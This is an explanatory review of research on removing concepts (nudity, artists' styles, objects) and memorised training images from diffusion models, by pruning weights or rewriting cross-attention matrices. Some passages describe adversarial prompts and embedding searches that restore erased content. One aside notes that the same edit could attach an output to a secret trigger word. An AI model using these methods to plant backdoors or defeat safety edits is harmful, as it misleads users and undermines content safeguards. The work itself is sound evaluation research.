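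To remove nudity, CAD zeroed 0.075% of the weights. This reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found across 4,702 prompts from 798 to 43. The best of the four other methods, ConceptPrune, reduced it to 62. CAD barely changed CLIP scores for ordinary prompts (31.32 before, 31.30 after).

The results in other models were less consistent. In Stable Diffusion v2.1, recognition of churches fell only from 90.6% to 38.0%, although recognition of each of the other nine classes fell below 7%. With at most 0.03% of the weights zeroed, the number of exposed body parts fell by 87% in SDXL and by 69% in Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer. Nguyen and colleagues take these reductions as evidence that the concept is localised in these models too. But nearly a third of the exposed body parts remained in Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the paper doesn't show whether zeroing more weights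 would remove them without harming other images.

### Weights that count against a concept

Zeroing weights with negative scores should make the concept appear more often. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on five classes that Stable Diffusion v1.4 sometimes fails to draw recognisably. For this test, they defined J as the negative of the ordinary training loss on five photographs of each class.

| Class | Recognised before | Recognised after | Other classes before | Other classes after |
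|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2% | 27.6% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| Chain saw | 69.0% | 98.2% | 79.2% | 76.3% |
| Church | 76.2% | 93.8% | 78.4% | 74.4% |
| Gas pump | 79.0% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| Tench (a fish) | 80.4% | 93.4% | 77.9% | 77.6% |

The negative weights, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as suppressing knowledge, need not be part of any mechanism for suppressing churches. If training has converged, the slope of the loss for each weight averages to about zero over all the training images, so a weight that helps with some images must, to first order, hinder others. Almost any weight should help with some concepts and hinder others simply because one network has to generate them all. The small losses in other classes fit this explanation.

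Nguyen and colleagues also erased concepts by doubling the negative weights instead of zeroing the positive ones. On average, recognition of the erased class fell to 3.5% and recognition of the other classes was 70.6%, compared with 1.6% and 70.4% when they zeroed the positive weights. Multiplying the negative weights by 1.5 had almost no effect, while multiplying them by 3 reduced recognition of the other classes to 35.8%.

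Nguyen and colleagues suppressed the same concepts by changing either of two separate groups of weights, those with positive scores or those with negative scores. Doubling the weights with negative scores didn't change the positive group, and the researchers acknowledge that the knowledge may still be in that group. The disappearance of churches from the images therefore doesn't by itself show that the edited weights stored the concept.

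### Many layers, but few weights in each

Basu, Zhao and colleagues had concluded from causal tracing that knowledge in the U-Net is distributed over many layers. Nguyen and colleagues present localisation as a contrasting hypothesis, but both can be true, because a concept can depend on only a few weights in each of many layers.

CAD can't show whether a concept depends on one layer or many, because it can zero only a fixed share of the weights in each row of each matrix. This limit prevents it from concentrating its deletions in one layer, even if that layer has all the highest scores. When it zeroes 149,000 weights across 16 feed-forward layers, it averages more than 9,000 per layer. Removing the limit, or zeroing the selected weights in one layer at a time, would show how much the effect depends on particular layers.

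The two methods also differ in that causal tracing tests activations and CAD tests weights. A layer can pass on information about a church without having weights that matter specifically for churches. Causal tracing would identify such a layer, but CAD would find little there that matters for churches.

### When one neuron serves several concepts

A common objection to removing neurons is that a neuron rarely responds to only one concept, so deleting it damages the others too. In ConceptPrune, erasing the English Springer, a dog breed, also removed a few related breeds. Chavhan and colleagues also tried to change the gender of people in images by deleting weights that scored higher for "man" than for "woman", or the reverse. This worked in 87% of cases on average, but sometimes the person disappeared.

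CAD has the same problem with similar painters. Erasing Rembrandt's style could affect Caravaggio's, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some weights are responsible for several concepts.

Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, measured the effect of removing whole neurons. They first used ESD to make Stable Diffusion v1.4 stop generating nudity, then looked for the neurons whose activity had changed most. Zeroing one neuron in each of 22 layers made the erasure more reliable, but worsened FID on ordinary prompts from 14.32 to 17.31. They suggest this is probably because these neurons are also used for other concepts.

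Their solution is to delete individual weights and let training choose which ones. They multiply each weight by a mask value that is either 0 or 1, and look for the mask M that minimises

E ‖ε_{θ⊙M}(x_t, c, t) − y‖²

Here θ⊙M is the set of weights after masking, c is the concept's prompt, and y is the noise prediction that the edited model should give. In the version based on ESD, y steers the image away from the concept. Training only selects which weights to remove and doesn't change the values of the rest.

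Gradient descent can't adjust a mask that contains only zeros and ones. Yang and colleagues therefore replace each mask value during training with

M_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 m_i))

which varies smoothly between 0 and 1. Each m_i starts at 1, which makes M_i about 0.99995, so the model is almost unchanged at first. After 250 training steps, the program zeroes the weights whose mask value is 0.5 or less and restores all the others to full strength.

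For nudity, the final mask removed 0.0012% of the weights, about 10,000 of the U-Net's 860 million. FID on ordinary prompts was 13.60, better than with ESD alone and much better than with whole neurons removed. CAD zeroed about 15 times as many weights for an object, and ConceptPrune about 100 times as many. The mask probably needs fewer because training selects weights that work together, while CAD and ConceptPrune score each weight separately and then zero a share of the weights in every row.

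Yang and colleagues then tested whether the concept stayed absent under adversarial prompts, which are designed to bring it back. The table shows how often it stayed absent with ESD alone and with a mask trained on ESD's objective. The two figures for adversarial prompts are for different sets of prompts.

| Concept | Ordinary prompts, ESD | Ordinary prompts, mask | Adversarial prompts, ESD | Adversarial prompts, mask |
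|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 80% | 95% | 40%, 39% | 86%, 82% |
| Tench | 100% | 100% | 78%, 86% | 92%, 98% |
| Parachute | 94% | 96% | 64%, 82% | 80%, 74% |
| Church | 86% | 88% | 58%, 64% | 64%, 68% |
| Garbage truck | 98% | 100% | 90%, 82% | 86%, 94% |

The mask helped greatly with nudity. It also erased Van Gogh's style on every ordinary prompt and on 90% and 86% of the adversarial ones. The gains were smaller for objects, and the mask did worse than ESD in two of the eight adversarial comparisons. UCE, which rewrites cross-attention weights, was about as robust as the mask for objects.

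Part of the improvement may come from pruning in general. Yang and colleagues also zeroed the smallest 10% of the weights, regardless of the concept, either before or after applying ESD. Both versions resisted adversarial prompts better than ESD alone. The learned mask worked best and removed far fewer weights, so choosing weights for the concept also seems to help.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on models edited with CAD. Two methods of writing adversarial prompts brought churches back in 40% and 48% of attempts, and nudity in 69% and 68%. The researchers argue that these results support localisation, because CAD resisted the prompts better than several other editing methods. But if the model had stored churches only in the zeroed weights, no prompt should have brought them back.

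Van Gogh's style can also be suppressed by removing either of two sets of weights. For styles, Yang and colleagues allowed the mask to remove only cross-attention weights, and most of those it removed were in the value matrices. ConceptPrune had weakened the same style by removing only feed-forward weights. The two sets have no weights in common, so neither can be the only one that matters.

### Directions instead of single weights

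Some researchers think that single weights and neurons are the wrong units to look for. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that a concept depends mainly on the directions of neurons, which are set by the proportions between each neuron's weights. Halving every key and value weight in cross-attention had almost no effect on images of a cat. Applying a small rotation to a whole layer changed the cat noticeably, and rotating each neuron separately ruined the image. This is a toy experiment on one concept, but it may help explain why zeroing weights works. Zeroing a few of a neuron's important weights changes the proportions between its weights, so it changes the neuron's direction as well as reducing its length.

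Other researchers use a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that describes a layer's output as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each feature corresponds to one concept, even when each neuron responds to several. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied these autoencoders to four cross-attention blocks of SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. Suppressing one feature removed nudity. They also suppressed the five most active features for churches one at a time, but none of these changes removed the building completely.

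These results are not evidence about the diffusion model's own neurons. In *A Single Neuron Works*, He, Weng and colleagues (2025) report that changing one neuron is enough to erase a concept, but that neuron belongs to an autoencoder they trained on the text embeddings. Xiahou and colleagues use their features to work out what a block's output should be without the concept, then retrain the whole block to produce it. So one feature can be enough to specify the change, but making it permanent may alter weights throughout the block.

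## Editing a concept by rewriting cross-attention weights

UCE and RECE remove objects by calculating new values for the key and value matrices in cross-attention. This does little other damage, whereas zeroing individual weights in the same layers damages many concepts at once. In a U-Net, the key and value matrices receive only text vectors as input, so one can choose new outputs for a word and use ordinary linear algebra to solve for the matrix that produces them.

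*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced the approach with a method called TIME, which is meant to change what a model assumes when the prompt leaves a detail unspecified. For example, Stable Diffusion draws red roses when given "a pack of roses". To make them blue, TIME takes this source prompt and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses", and pairs each token in the first with the same token in the second. It then changes the matrices so that "roses" in the first prompt produces nearly the same keys and values that "roses" originally produced in the second. The text encoder has already mixed the meaning of "blue" into the second prompt's vector for "roses", so TIME doesn't use the vector for "blue" directly.

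### Solving for the new matrix

Let W₀ be an original key or value matrix, W its replacement, c_i the text vector to edit, and c_i* the vector whose output it should receive. TIME minimises

Σ_i ‖W c_i − W₀ c_i*‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

The first term measures how far the matrix's output for the edited word is from the new target. The second penalises every change to the matrix, so a larger λ gives a weaker edit. This penalty is the same in all directions, so it can't protect any particular concept.

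Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, therefore replaced it with a list of concepts to protect. Their method, UCE, minimises

Σ_{i∈E} ‖W c_i − W₀ c_i*‖² + Σ_{j∈P} ‖W c_j − W₀ c_j‖²

where E is the set of concepts to edit and P the set to protect. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

Σ_{i∈E} (W c_i − W₀ c_i*) c_iᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} (W c_j − W₀ c_j) c_jᵀ = 0

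Collecting the terms that contain W and multiplying by an inverse gives the solution:

W = ( Σ_{i∈E} W₀ c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} W₀ c_j c_jᵀ ) ( Σ_{i∈E} c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} c_j c_jᵀ )⁻¹

The second bracket is a 768 × 768 matrix, and each listed vector raises its rank by at most one. With fewer than 768 vectors in total, the matrix has no inverse, so Gandikota and colleagues also protect the 768 coordinate directions of the text space. If P contains only those directions, scaled by λ, UCE reduces to TIME. *SPEED* (2025) writes the solution with separate weights for the two sums, which lets a user balance erasure against protection.

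The choice of c_i* determines what kind of edit this is. To erase a painter's style, UCE uses the vector for a general word such as "art", and to suppress nudity it uses the empty prompt. To change the gender balance of a profession, it adds multiples of the vectors for "male" and "female" to the profession's own vector. (Someone who wants to tamper with a model can use the same calculation to attach an output to a secret trigger word.)

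*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) says one advantage of UCE is that erasure needs only text vectors, with no sample images and no gradients through the network. Gender edits do need images, because the program has to measure the gender balance after each adjustment. An edit with TIME takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

### What 2.2% of the weights amounts to

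Both methods edit the key and value matrices in all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4, 32 matrices in total. Each has 768 columns, one for each entry of a text vector. The number of rows depends on how many channels the U-Net has at that depth.

| Rows per matrix | Layers | Weights in keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 5 | 2,457,600 |
| 640 | 5 | 4,915,200 |
| 1,280 | 6 | 11,796,480 |
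| All | 16 | 19,169,280 |

The total is 2.2% of the U-Net's 859,520,964 weights, which agrees with the share that Orgad and colleagues give.

The edit itself is much simpler than 19 million changed weights suggest. W₀ stands at the left of every term in the first bracket of the solution, so it can come out in front, giving W = W₀M with

M = ( Σ_{i∈E} c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} c_j c_jᵀ ) ( Σ_{i∈E} c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} c_j c_jᵀ )⁻¹

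M depends only on text vectors, so it is the same for all 32 matrices. A developer could therefore leave the U-Net's weights unchanged, multiply the text vectors by M before they enter the U-Net, and get the same images as the edited model would produce. If the edit concerns a single vector, M differs from the identity matrix by a rank-one matrix, which can be described with 1,536 numbers.

An edit that is equivalent to translating the prompt shows that the cross-attention weights control how a concept's name reaches whatever parts of the network draw it, but not that those weights stored the concept. The equivalence fails if the edit changes only some layers, because the others still receive the original name. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues made an edit of this kind to the layers they had located, but even theirs redirects a word and leaves the rest of the U-Net unchanged.

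### Why related concepts change too

A case with two-dimensional text vectors shows what the solution does to words on neither list. Let W₀ be the identity matrix, so that every vector is its own output. The edit sends the concept (1, 0) to the output (0, 1) and protects (0, 1). The second bracket is then the identity matrix, and the first gives

W = [0 0 ; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both requirements hold exactly. A related concept at (0.8, 0.6), which nobody listed, moves to (0, 1.4). Its output changes by (−0.8, 0.8), which is 0.8 times the change in the edited concept's output, because 0.8 of it lies along the edited direction.

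Adding the related concept to the protected list helps only partly. There are now three requirements but only two dimensions, so least squares spreads the error over all three requirements.

| Text vector | Original output | Related concept unlisted | Related concept protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.32, 0.68) |
| (0, 1), protected | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |
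| (0.8, 0.6), related | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.40, 1.00) |

The related concept now moves half as far, but the edit is incomplete, and the concept that didn't move before now does. Real text vectors have 768 dimensions, which leaves far more room to edit one concept without moving others. Words with similar vectors still conflict, since a matrix can't map "doctor" and "physician" to very different outputs without large changes along the few directions that separate them.

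Some spillover is desirable. The edit to "roses" should also turn "a vase of roses" blue, and it does so for the same reason it may affect poppies.

The example also shows why this kind of erasure may be incomplete. With λ = 0.1 and no protected list, TIME's solution has the rows (1/11, 0) and (10/11, 1). The concept's vector now gives roughly (0.09, 0.91), but the input (11, −10) gives exactly (1, 0), the concept's old output. In the full model, M almost always has an inverse when the objective includes such a penalty, so some text vector still produces the erased concept's original keys and values in every layer. That vector may be unlike anything the text encoder produces from a real prompt.

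RECE builds on UCE by calculating vectors that bring the concept back and then erasing those as well. Per-class results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this extra step matters for some classes but not others. For cassette players, chain saws, gas pumps and French horns, UCE alone reduced recognition to zero, and RECE gave identical figures. For garbage trucks, UCE left 15.6% of images recognisable and RECE left none, but RECE also lowered recognition of the other classes from 77.5% to 65.4%. For churches, RECE made a similar improvement without such a drop in the other classes.

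### How well single edits work

Orgad and colleagues tested TIME on pairs of prompts, each with a source such as "a dog" and a destination such as "a green dog". Each pair came with five related prompts that the edit should change ("a puppy") and five neighbouring ones that it should not ("a cat"). They wrote 147 pairs and kept the 104 for which Stable Diffusion v1.4 could reliably generate the destination. An image counted as changed if CLIP matched it better to the destination prompt than to the source prompt.

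| Measure | Unedited model | After TIME | Unedited model with the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt changes (efficacy) | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Related prompts change (generality) | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Neighbouring prompts stay the same (specificity) | 90.1% | 68.3% | 90.1% |
| FID | 12.67 | 12.10 | 12.67 |

Specificity fell by 22 percentage points while FID slightly improved. The edit damaged the concepts closest to its target, which rarely appear in the ordinary captions used for FID.

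On a validation set of eight edits, raising λ from 0.1 to 1,000 lowered generality from 67.8% to 57.0% and raised specificity only from 65.4% to 68.0%. Editing the value matrices alone gave 59.8% generality and 69.4% specificity, so editing the keys as well increased generality but reduced specificity. Training the text encoder towards the same target took about ten minutes per edit and did worse than TIME, with 57.9% generality and 47.4% specificity at its best setting.

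TIME also worked best for things the model could already draw when asked. The unedited model's success with the destination prompt correlated with the success of the edit (0.73), as one would expect if the edit redirects the prompt to abilities the model already has.

### Many edits at once

The method can make several edits at once by adding each edit's terms to the sums. With 82 edits together, TIME kept 89% efficacy and 75% generality, but specificity was only 47%, meaning that neighbouring prompts were about as likely to change as to stay the same.

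Orgad and colleagues saw a clear case of the same problem when they tried to balance the genders shown for 35 professions. Before editing, only 4% of images of a chief executive showed women. On a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (one gender only), editing each profession individually lowered the average bias from 0.57 to 0.28, while editing them together lowered it only to 0.48. Making software developers more often female also made chief executives more often female. Professions with the same stereotypical gender affected one another most.

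The individual edits were hard to control too. The best λ ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks. The share of teachers depicted as female fell from 84.8% to 35.2%, past the target, while the share for nurses fell only from 100% to 92%.

UCE deals with this interference in rounds. In each round, it generates test images, adjusts the professions still unbalanced, and moves those within 5% of the target to the protected list. Gandikota and colleagues report that this reduced average bias from 0.67 to 0.22. In the same test, TIME reached 0.44, or 0.31 with a protected list. The list therefore accounts for much of UCE's improvement over TIME, and the step-by-step adjustment accounts for the rest.

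UCE also erased objects without protecting any others. Recognition of the erased ImageNette class fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, while recognition of the other nine classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. ImageNette classes such as church and golf ball are less alike than dog and cat, so this is an easier test of specificity. UCE was less effective on nudity, which it reduced by 49%, compared with 64% for a version of ESD that trains the U-Net's weights outside cross-attention. Many prompts that lead to nude images probably never use the word "nudity", so editing that word's vector would have little effect on them.

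To find the limit, Gandikota and colleagues erased some artists from a set of 1,000 and protected the rest. LPIPS in the table measures how different the original and edited models' images look for the same prompt and seed.

| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 | |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
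| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

After 500 erasures, the model could no longer follow the test captions, even though they had nothing to do with the erased artists. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. A simpler explanation, which the algebra allows, is that the edit damaged how the model reads text but left its ability to draw intact. Five hundred names can span up to 500 of the 768 dimensions of the text space. If the edit maps them all to the output for "art", ordinary words that use those dimensions lose much of their meaning.

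Protecting many artists also helps preserve the images of artists who are neither erased nor protected. With ten artists erased, those images stayed almost unchanged only when at least 500 other artists were protected. Other closed-form methods may handle more edits at once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one, EMCID, that combines training with closed-form updates and scales to over 1,000 simultaneous edits.

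### Edits written by a language model

TIME and UCE apply one formula to every edit. In *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model does better by writing a new program for each edit. In this method, which they call weight-space programming, the language model reads a task description and writes code that constructs the change to the weights. They tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 24 edits drawn at random from TIME's 104. The programs could change the same 32 matrices of Stable Diffusion v1.4.

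A program returns up to eight update directions, each a pattern of changes across the matrices. A separate search then combines at most four of them into the final edit, trying 24 sets of coefficients. The search favours edits that shift the CLIP score towards the new description, and penalises those that alter results for a set of protected prompts or lose the subject.

Astra's program for turning "a cat" into "a green cat" shows what such code can add. It wrote 15 further pairs of prompts, with cats in other scenes and styles, and 30 texts to preserve. It also collected text vectors that must not change at all, including those of the empty prompt. These matter for every image, because Stable Diffusion compares its prediction for the prompt with its prediction for an empty one at each step. If the columns of H are perpendicular unit vectors that span this protected set, the projection

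Π = I − HHᵀ

removes the protected part of any input. The program built every direction D so that DH = 0, and any combination of such directions leaves the protected keys and values unchanged. UCE, by contrast, only adds a penalty for changing them. All 24 of Astra's first programs used a projection like this and none of Opus's did.

Gao and colleagues compared the programs with TIME, UCE and three stronger baselines. The first was UCE with the shared protected prompts. The second was a hand-written extension of TIME with more prompt templates, the protected prompts and the same coefficient search. The third tried 24 random variants of the conventional edits. Once all the edits were final, the researchers tested them with prompts describing new scenes or neighbouring subjects, none of which any program had used. A vision-language model judged whether the subject was present and whether the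 image matched the new description.

| Method | Edited prompt: subject and description correct | New scenes: subject and description correct | New scenes: CLIP prefers new description | Neighbouring subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 71.2% | 28.0% | 55.1% | 71.7% |
| UCE | 40.6% | 21.5% | 46.9% | 73.0% |
| UCE with protected prompts | 39.6% | 20.8% | 40.3% | 86.8% |
| Hand-written extension of TIME | 74.7% | 27.7% | 81.2% | 78.5% |
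| Random search | 75.0% | 32.0% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| Astra, first program | 73.6% | 37.7% | 80.6% | 84.5% |
| Astra, rewritten program | 73.3% | 28.0% | 86.8% | 78.2% |
| Opus, first program | 59.7% | 30.4% | 63.3% | 85.8% |
| Opus, rewritten program | 74.3% | 30.8% | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Unedited model, new description as prompt | 78.8% | 40.4% | 79.6% | |

On the edited prompt, the programs did no better than the hand-written extension or random search. In new scenes, Astra's first programs beat the hand-written extension by 10.0 points (95% interval 4.7 to 15.4) and came close to the 40.4% the unedited model reached when given the new description directly. They also preserved neighbouring subjects better, by 5.9 points.

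It is less clear how far to trust the 10-point gain. Gao and colleagues had preregistered a different comparison, between Opus's rewritten programs and the baselines, and it showed no advantage over the strongest baselines. The Astra result is one of 288 comparisons, and it remains significant after a lenient correction for multiple comparisons but not after the strictest one. Five other models that judged a sample of 144 images also favoured Astra's programs, but when they had to say whether the change appeared on the subject itself, the advantage mostly shrank and every interval included zero. A human rater's answers to a similar question gave an advantage of 4.2 points, with an interval from −10.4 to 18.8.

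The source of the gain is also unknown. The researchers tried to add Astra's projection to the hand-written extension, but their implementation projected the outputs as well as the inputs, so it didn't test the intended change. That version improved success in new scenes by 1.0 point, well within the uncertainty.

To refine its first program, each language model received scores and sample images from the first round, typically about 900 images per edit, and wrote a second program. Astra's second programs scored 6.2 points higher on the CLIP measure, but 9.7 points lower on success in new scenes and 6.2 points lower on specificity. Opus's scored 17.6 points higher on the CLIP measure and 5.5 points lower on specificity, with no clear change in success.

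An edit can score well on the CLIP measure even if it loses its subject, since a green picture with no cat may still be closer to "a green cat" than to "a cat". The hand-written extension showed this problem, scoring 26.0 points higher than TIME on the CLIP measure but succeeding equally often in new scenes. In a further test on 23 objects, a similar extension scored 21.4 points higher than TIME on CLIP, but had no lead when the subject also had to be present. TIME's original 69% for related prompts comes from the same kind of measure, so it probably overstates how often the edit produced the intended picture.

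Specificity needs a similar check against how much an edit changes, because a model that changes nothing scores well on it. For 4 of the 24 edits, the search on Opus's first programs chose no change. UCE with protected prompts had the highest specificity in the table but succeeded on only 39.6% of the edited prompts. Still, the protected prompts raised UCE's specificity by 13.9 points and lowered its success on the edited prompt by only 1.0 point. The researchers discarded any test prompt that matched a protected one, so the protection must have extended beyond those exact prompts.

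### Models without separate cross-attention

The least-squares solution also works for any other model whose key and value matrices receive fixed text vectors, including SDXL and transformers that keep cross-attention, such as PixArt-α. In FLUX, a word's vector depends on the unfinished image from the second block onward. The vector therefore differs between images and between denoising steps, so there is no single c_i to put into the objective.

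One way around this is to edit the text vectors before the first block. The edit to a U-Net is equivalent to multiplying those vectors by M, and FLUX's architecture allows the same multiplication. The text encoder is a bigger obstacle, because FLUX takes its main text vectors from T5, which probably made closed-form edits fail in DeepFloyd IF. An edit would have to cover the whole sequence of text vectors, and the more vectors it changes, the harder it is to protect everything else.

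The evidence from these newer models comes from other interventions, such as giving FLUX's most influential blocks a neutral prompt or zeroing weights in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Neither result includes specificity for closely related concepts, such as whether an edit to "dog" also changes cats, so they can't be compared directly with TIME or UCE.

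## Whether memorised training images sit in a few neurons

It is hard to prove that a network no longer contains a concept, because there is no single correct picture of a church or of Van Gogh's style. Testing whether an edit has removed a memorised image is easier, because software can compare each output with the training image.

Most of this work uses the same 500 captions from the training data of Stable Diffusion v1.4. For 112 of them, the model reproduces the training image almost pixel for pixel, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. For the other 388, it reproduces only a template, such as the same phone case with a different pattern.

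### Searching for the neurons behind one image

Hintersdorf and colleagues developed NeMo, a method that searches the 5,760 neurons in the seven cross-attention value layers of the U-Net's first half and middle block. They chose these layers because value layers in the second half barely affected copying. Silencing key layers (setting their output to zero) often made images match their prompts less well, and silencing neurons in convolutions didn't stop the copying.

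NeMo first needs a quick measure of memorisation. It runs a single denoising step from ten different noise images and computes for each one

δ = ε_θ(x_T, T, y) − x_T

where x_T is the starting noise. It then takes the highest SSIM between any two of these differences. A prompt counts as memorised if the score is above 0.428, which is the mean for 50,000 ordinary prompts plus one standard deviation.

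Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain why this works. Let x̂ be the finished image (in compressed form) that the model's first noise prediction implies. Then

δ = (1/√(1 − ᾱ_T) − 1) · x_T − √(ᾱ_T/(1 − ᾱ_T)) · x̂

If ᾱ_T is 0.005, for example, the factor is 0.0025 for the starting noise and 0.071 for x̂, so δ depends much more on x̂. With a memorised prompt, x̂ is already close to the training image at the first step, whatever the noise, so δ is similar every time.

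The search for neurons then has three stages:

1. NeMo compares each neuron's activity on the memorised prompt with its activity on ordinary prompts, using z = (a − μ)/σ. Here a is the neuron's average absolute activation for this prompt, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over ordinary prompts.
2. It silences every neuron whose z is above 5 or below −5. If the prompt still counts as memorised, it lowers this threshold by 0.25, adds the most active neurons in each layer, and tries again.
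3. Once the score is below 0.428, it reactivates the candidates while the others stay silent, first by layer and then one neuron at a time. It drops those whose reactivation doesn't bring the score back above 0.428.

The third stage reduced the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim images and from 674.5 to 21 for templates. Four neurons contain 3,072 weights, fewer than four per million of the U-Net's weights. NeMo found a single neuron for 28 of the verbatim images and five or fewer for two thirds of them. About a third of the template prompts involved 50 neurons or more.

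The table shows the median similarity between generated and training images for the verbatim prompts.

| Change | SSCD |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83 |
| Random neurons silenced, same number and layers | 0.80 |
| NeMo's neurons silenced | 0.09 |
| One random token added to the prompt | 0.59 |
| Four random tokens added to the prompt | 0.09 |

The random control shows that the choice of neurons matters. Silencing up to 750 of the chosen neurons hardly changed FID on ordinary prompts, so they matter little for other images. Together, these results are good evidence that the output of memorised images can be controlled through these neurons.

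The drop in copying after silencing a few neurons is weak evidence that they store the image, because adding four random tokens to the prompt reduced copying just as much while every neuron stayed active. Those tokens can't have removed the image from the network. Kim and colleagues similarly interpret the silencing as disrupting the prompt's ability to reproduce the image. The results also fit Hintersdorf and colleagues' own account, in which these neurons trigger copying that other parts of the network carry out.

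A single neuron is unlikely to contain a whole picture. It has 768 weights, while the compressed image has 16,384 numbers, so the neuron could hold at most a short code that the rest of the network turns into a picture. Some neurons are also involved in producing several images. Two neurons in the first value layer, one linked to people and the other to podcast covers, account for 17% of the verbatim prompts.

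NeMo can also undercount the neurons involved. Suppose copying needs two neurons to be active together, so silencing either one stops it. The third stage drops whichever neuron it reactivates first and keeps the other, so NeMo reports only one.

### Weights that many memorised images share

*Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) searched the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5 instead. Its method is almost the same as ConceptPrune's, but it considers the top 1% of each row rather than the top 2%, and compares memorised prompts with an empty prompt.

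They drew ten random groups of ten prompts from the 500 and found that the marked weights overlapped heavily between groups. Zeroing the weights found with one group reduced copying on the other 490 prompts, and FID stayed close to the original model's. This zeroed about 1% of the weights searched. That is roughly half a million weights, more than 100 times as many as four neurons contain.

The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageNette, repeating 100 of the images 50 times each to make the model memorise them. An extraction attack, which generates many images per prompt and looks for near-identical ones, recovered eight of the 100 before pruning and none afterwards.

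Chavhan and colleagues conclude that memorisation resides in a compact and potentially unique part of the model. But the Wanda score would select some of the same weights for any set of prompts. The score depends partly on a weight's size, which is the same for every prompt, so the largest weights tend to rank highly. Weights that respond to text in general can also score higher than they do for an empty prompt. The paper doesn't report how much the selected weights overlap between groups of ordinary prompts, which would be a useful baseline.

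The effect on the other 490 prompts is stronger evidence that copying uses shared weights. It also makes it less likely that those weights store the images, because weights chosen using ten images are unlikely to contain the details of hundreds of others.

### Finding another input that produces the image

Both methods test the pruned model mainly with the original captions. Kowalczuk and colleagues, who include all five NeMo researchers, asked whether a different input could still produce the image. Their method, DoRI, keeps the pruned model's weights fixed and trains the text embedding, using the ordinary training loss on the memorised image. Training starts from the original caption's embedding, which has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers. Each update uses new noise and newly chosen denoising steps, so that the trained embedding works from any starting noise.

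The researchers then generate ten images from the embedding and count the training image as reproduced if at least one has an SSCD above 0.7. Before pruning, the original captions reproduced 98% of the 112 verbatim images. The table shows the results after pruning, with a control group of images that the unpruned model had not memorised.

| Search steps | Memorised images, after NeMo | Memorised images, after Wanda pruning | Images never memorised |
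|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 18% | 0% |
| 25 | 94% | 49% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 73% | 2% |
| 100 | 100% | 86% | 8% |
| 150 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

The paper's main results, also for 50 steps, are 72% for Wanda pruning and 0% for the control, so the figures vary slightly between tables.

The control matters because the embedding has more than three times as many numbers as the compressed image, so a long enough search might find an embedding that reproduces any picture, memorised or not. After 1,000 steps, the researchers could reproduce all 100 of the ordinary photographs they tried. A reproduced image is therefore evidence of memorisation only if the search takes far fewer steps than it does for an ordinary image. The difference between memorised and control images is very large at 50 steps, but by 150 the search also reproduces a quarter of the control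 images.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried limiting the length (norm) of the embedding. Embeddings of real captions have a length of about 250, and the shortest they could produce from actual tokens was about 220. When they capped the length at 220, ordinary images took 10,000 steps to reproduce, compared with about 500 without a cap. Memorised images still appeared within 50 steps, even after pruning.

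The search also works from random embeddings far from the original caption. Within 50 steps, it reproduced 99% of the images after NeMo and 78% after Wanda pruning. In a test on one image, all 100 random starts led to embeddings that produced it. These embeddings were widely scattered and mostly close to their starting points, so many unrelated inputs can lead to the same picture.

### Why a backup can go unnoticed

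Redundancy can make a memorised image seem to be stored in fewer places than it is. Suppose two parts of a network can each produce a copy of the image, with strengths a = 1.0 and b = 0.9, and the output depends only on the stronger one, max(a, b).

| Part removed | Strength of the copy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 |
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| b | 1.0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1.0 |

Parts a and b together account for the whole output, but removing one at a time suggests that a matters a little and b doesn't matter at all. A researcher who ranks parts by these losses and deletes only the highest-ranked one, a, leaves 90% of the copy's strength.

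NeMo partly avoids this problem by silencing all the candidates before reactivating any. With a and b both silent, reactivating either would bring back the copy, so NeMo would keep both on its list. But it can find only backups that are active for the original caption.

Suppose instead that the caption gives a = 1.0 and b = 0.1, while another input gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Removing a stops the copying for the caption, so b looks irrelevant, but the other input still produces a copy of strength 0.9. DoRI searches for such inputs.

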